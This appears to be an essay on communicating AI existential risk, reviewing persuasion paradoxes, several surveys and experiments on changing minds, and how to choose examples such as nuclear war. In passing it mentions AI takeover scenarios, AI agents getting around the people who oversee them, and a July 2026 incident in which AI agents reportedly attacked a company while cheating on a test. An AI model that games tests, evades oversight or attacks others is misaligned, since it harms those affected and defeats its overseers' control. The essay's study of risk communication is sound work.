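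The usual complaint about arguments for existential risk from AI is that they are vague. Nielsen quotes an AI investor who said that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". A listener may also take the lack of detail to mean that nobody has thought about the details.

General arguments depend heavily on what their words mean. In September 2016, in *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Alexander invited readers of his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, to read essays about AI risk and answer questions about them. In the comments, one reader found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if its only goal was to turn the universe into paperclips. Another replied that writers on the subject use "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems quickly and efficiently, whatever the goal. The first reader was using the word in a different sense, so he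 had good reason to reject the argument as he understood it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the sources of such disagreements in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It uses language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, including those behind 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The guests left about 40% of their definitions unstated, perhaps because they thought them obvious.

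Podcast guests are not typical of the public, and the models had to infer the unstated premises, although two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. The findings still suggest choosing examples that bear on disputed claims about cause and effect, such as AI agents getting around the people who oversee them. A vivid account of the suffering in a nuclear war is less useful, because it supports a point that hardly anyone disputes.

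### Why a strong warning is hard to give

Nielsen describes several "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about existential risk. One is that a fully convincing route to extinction would be dangerous to publish. The best argument that anyone could cheaply build an antimatter bomb would be working instructions. Even showing that antimatter is a little easier to make than people thought would both strengthen the argument and increase the danger. Responsible people therefore leave out the details, and critics dismiss what remains. Nielsen understands the critics' frustration but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving.

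Sometimes a hint is enough to set people working on a dangerous idea. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published the remark in 1974. Nielsen says it led at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as he knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is still hard to get.

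The paradox applies only to information that would help someone cause harm. Explaining that a false warning could lead to nuclear war doesn't help anyone cause one, but publishing a way to fool a particular radar might. The paradox also doesn't excuse every vague argument, because anyone can claim to know a way to cause harm that is too dangerous to reveal. Someone who does know of one can show it in confidence to independent experts, who can then say publicly whether it convinced them.

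The second paradox is that a strong warning changes what people do, and so may prevent what it predicts. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and there is a 20% chance that they will act. The overall risk is then 25%. A scientist publishes that figure, and her warning raises the chance that governments act to 80%. The overall risk falls to 10%, so her published estimate is now too high.

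Before critics call a warning a false alarm because no catastrophe followed, they should ask whether people did anything about the danger. Nielsen's example is climate change. Fear of warming has helped drive investment in renewable energy, which he estimated in 2023 had recently been growing about 15% a year, compared with a few percent at most for fossil fuels. If warming turns out milder than early warnings suggested, those warnings may be part of the reason.

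Giving separate estimates of the risk with and without action avoids some of this confusion, but a warning may also change behaviour for the worse. A government that hears how powerful AI could become might hurry to build it before a rival does.

### Rejecting the risk along with the example

Nielsen claims that using rogue AI as an example of existential risk leads people to dismiss the risk altogether. People are used to controlling their machines, so many find a takeover hard to believe and don't consider the risk any further. Nielsen thinks the paperclip story has this effect particularly often. He mentions that it irritates Steven Pinker, whom he considers otherwise quite sympathetic to concerns about existential risk.

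Alexander's readers had the same trouble with the story. One thought it implausible that anyone would build a general intelligence, teach it everything from metallurgy to manipulation, and then use it only to make paperclips. Another replied that the story was only "a simplified example" and that nobody expected people to give a real system that goal. The first reader had found a weakness in the example but did not address its point, that an AI can pursue a harmless-sounding goal in harmful ways. Whoever chose the example is partly to blame, because a story about an office assistant or a trading system could have made the same point with less distraction.

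Nielsen has no survey showing how common this reaction is, and the best available evidence is mixed. In Field's survey, experts who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Nielsen would predict this correlation, but it doesn't show which belief led to the other. But 37% of the experts expected AI to remain a tool and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some must have believed both.

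Giving two unrelated examples reduces the problem. If a speaker describes both an AI takeover and a person using AI to make a pathogen, a listener who finds the takeover absurd still has a reason to keep listening.

### What the experiments found

Several studies have tested whether arguments about existential risk change people's minds, but few have compared different kinds of argument.

In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Alexander describes assigning about 3,000 of his readers one of five essays, based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in effect, even though they emphasised different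 parts of the argument. Only about 2% of the readers had never heard of the debate. One commenter suggested that some readers might have reported more concern because they liked Alexander and knew what he was trying to persuade them of.

The change at a Harvard event in March 2026 looks much bigger. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

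The medians exaggerate the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from one range (40% to 60%) to the next (60% to 80%). The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The table from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Had heard or read about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
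|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, probably because the others already knew many of the arguments. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people. Everyone had chosen to attend, and there was no control group to show how much answers would have changed after an hour on some other subject. Soares also wrote the study, with Kestin. They treat the audience's increased confidence as further evidence that people had really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right.

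Hearing counterarguments may affect people's estimates of AI risk as much as hearing the arguments does. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy" poll that tested the organization's list of arguments on members of the American public. According to Pulse Augur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary, estimates rose by an average of 1.3% when people saw only the arguments. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. Both the poll and the summary are too rough to support much, but they suggest that a speaker who tests her message without objections will overestimate how well it works.

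Field came closer to comparing a scenario with a general argument. He surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each one a randomly chosen reading:

- Stuart Russell's general case for concern about AI.
- An older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies.
- A vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner.
- A WIRED article that did not mention existential risk.

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Their views changed little, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. They judged Russell's text the most convincing. When Field asked what they found implausible, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text if evenly split, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts also differed in author, subject and quality,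 and any of these could have hidden an advantage for one kind of argument.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last overall.

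This result is useful to campaigners, but it is easy to misread. People ranked the messages against one another, so the test can't show whether any message changed what they believed. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can pull down the theme's average, as happened with mental health. Weapons of mass destruction are a more specific subject than existential risk, but the two also differ in other ways, and news about international security may have made weapons seem more urgent that month. The test also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have made loss of control feel less abstract.

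None of these studies settles whether a specific example works better than a general argument. A good trial would give similar people a specific and a general message about the same danger, equal in length and from the same author, and measure their beliefs again weeks later. It would also need a placebo. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on personalised stories about American science funding, had some people write with an AI system about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours, so it could separate the effect of the policy content from the effect of writing with AI.

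There is better evidence on whether existential warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about these present problems than about catastrophe. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that the debate should not be "either-or".

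The experiments measured individual worries soon after people read a few headlines. They can't show whether warnings about extinction take up time that legislators would otherwise spend on present harms, or whether companies use those warnings to avoid criticism, as the writer in The Wire Science suspects.

### Using an example one thinks unlikely

The example most likely to hold an audience's attention may be one the speaker considers improbable. She may still have legitimate reasons to use it, because teachers simplify all the time and the scenario that worries her most may be too technical to explain or too dangerous to describe. Nielsen and Eisenpress both tell their readers what their examples are for, so neither presents them as forecasts.

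On the other hand, research on the conjunction fallacy suggests that people tend to overestimate the probability of whatever they can picture clearly, and a disclaimer may not fully correct for that. In the four-route example, nuclear war contributes only 0.04 percentage points to a total of 6.9%. A speaker who held those estimates but talked only about nuclear war could mislead her listeners without saying anything false, because they would reasonably assume that nuclear war made up most of her concern, when it made up less than 1%.

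Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children, partly to create political demand for measures that would also reduce the gravest risks. They consider vivid stories of present harm relevant to the campaign "regardless of how common they may be". In their defence, the harms are real, and voters are entitled to act on whatever matters most to them. But someone who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots has not agreed to support limits on advanced AI, and may feel used if she learns that the organisers cared mainly about those limits. The law she wanted might also pass without reducing the risk of a pathogen or an AI takeover at all.

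One of Alexander's readers worried that people concerned about AI risk might be moving from "convincing people" to "directly persuading them". Convincing someone means giving her reasons she can check, while persuasion in his sense means using whatever works. A speaker can test an example by asking whether it would still work if she said how likely she thinks it is and why she chose it. An example would pass if she could introduce it by saying, "I don't expect this to happen, but it shows how a system could cause harm that nobody intended." It would fail if it only worked when the audience thought it likely.

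### A weak and a sound use of the nuclear example

Suppose a speaker has a minute to explain why she worries about AI, and decides to mention nuclear war. A weak version might be:

> AI could hack into missile silos and launch every nuclear weapon on Earth, which would kill us all. That's why experts say AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

She has chosen one of the least likely routes to nuclear war, because launching the missiles would take more than hacking into a silo. RAND expected some people to survive even if every warhead exploded. The experts who signed the 2023 statement asked for both dangers to be priorities but did not call them equal. A listener who looks up any of these points will find she was wrong, and since she gave no other reason for concern, he may decide there isn't one.

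A sound version takes a little longer:

> AI could make nuclear war more likely, for example if a government feared that a rival's AI could find and destroy its missiles. Such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people, though probably not everyone. I worry about extinction for a different reason. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms us at almost everything, and in July 2026 AI agents attacked another company while trying to cheat on a test. I don't think we know how to make sure more capable systems do what we want.

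Here she claims only that AI could increase the danger of nuclear war, and she uses the best-supported way that could happen. She calls the war a catastrophe but doesn't claim that it would end humanity. Her reason for fearing extinction is separate from the nuclear example, and she supports it with an event that her listeners can look up.

A critic could still object that nobody has measured how much a rival's AI would increase the chance of war, that better warning systems might reduce it, and that the July attack is weak evidence of lasting hostility to people. These objections address what she believes, and answering them would lead to the questions that determine how large the risk is. She should drop the example if the critic shows that AI makes nuclear war less likely, but she can keep her reason for worrying about extinction.

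The sound version is less dramatic, and no experiment has shown that it would persuade more people. She can adapt it to her audience. An official who oversees missile warning systems needs to hear only the part about nuclear war, because preventing a nuclear war is worth the effort whatever he thinks about extinction.
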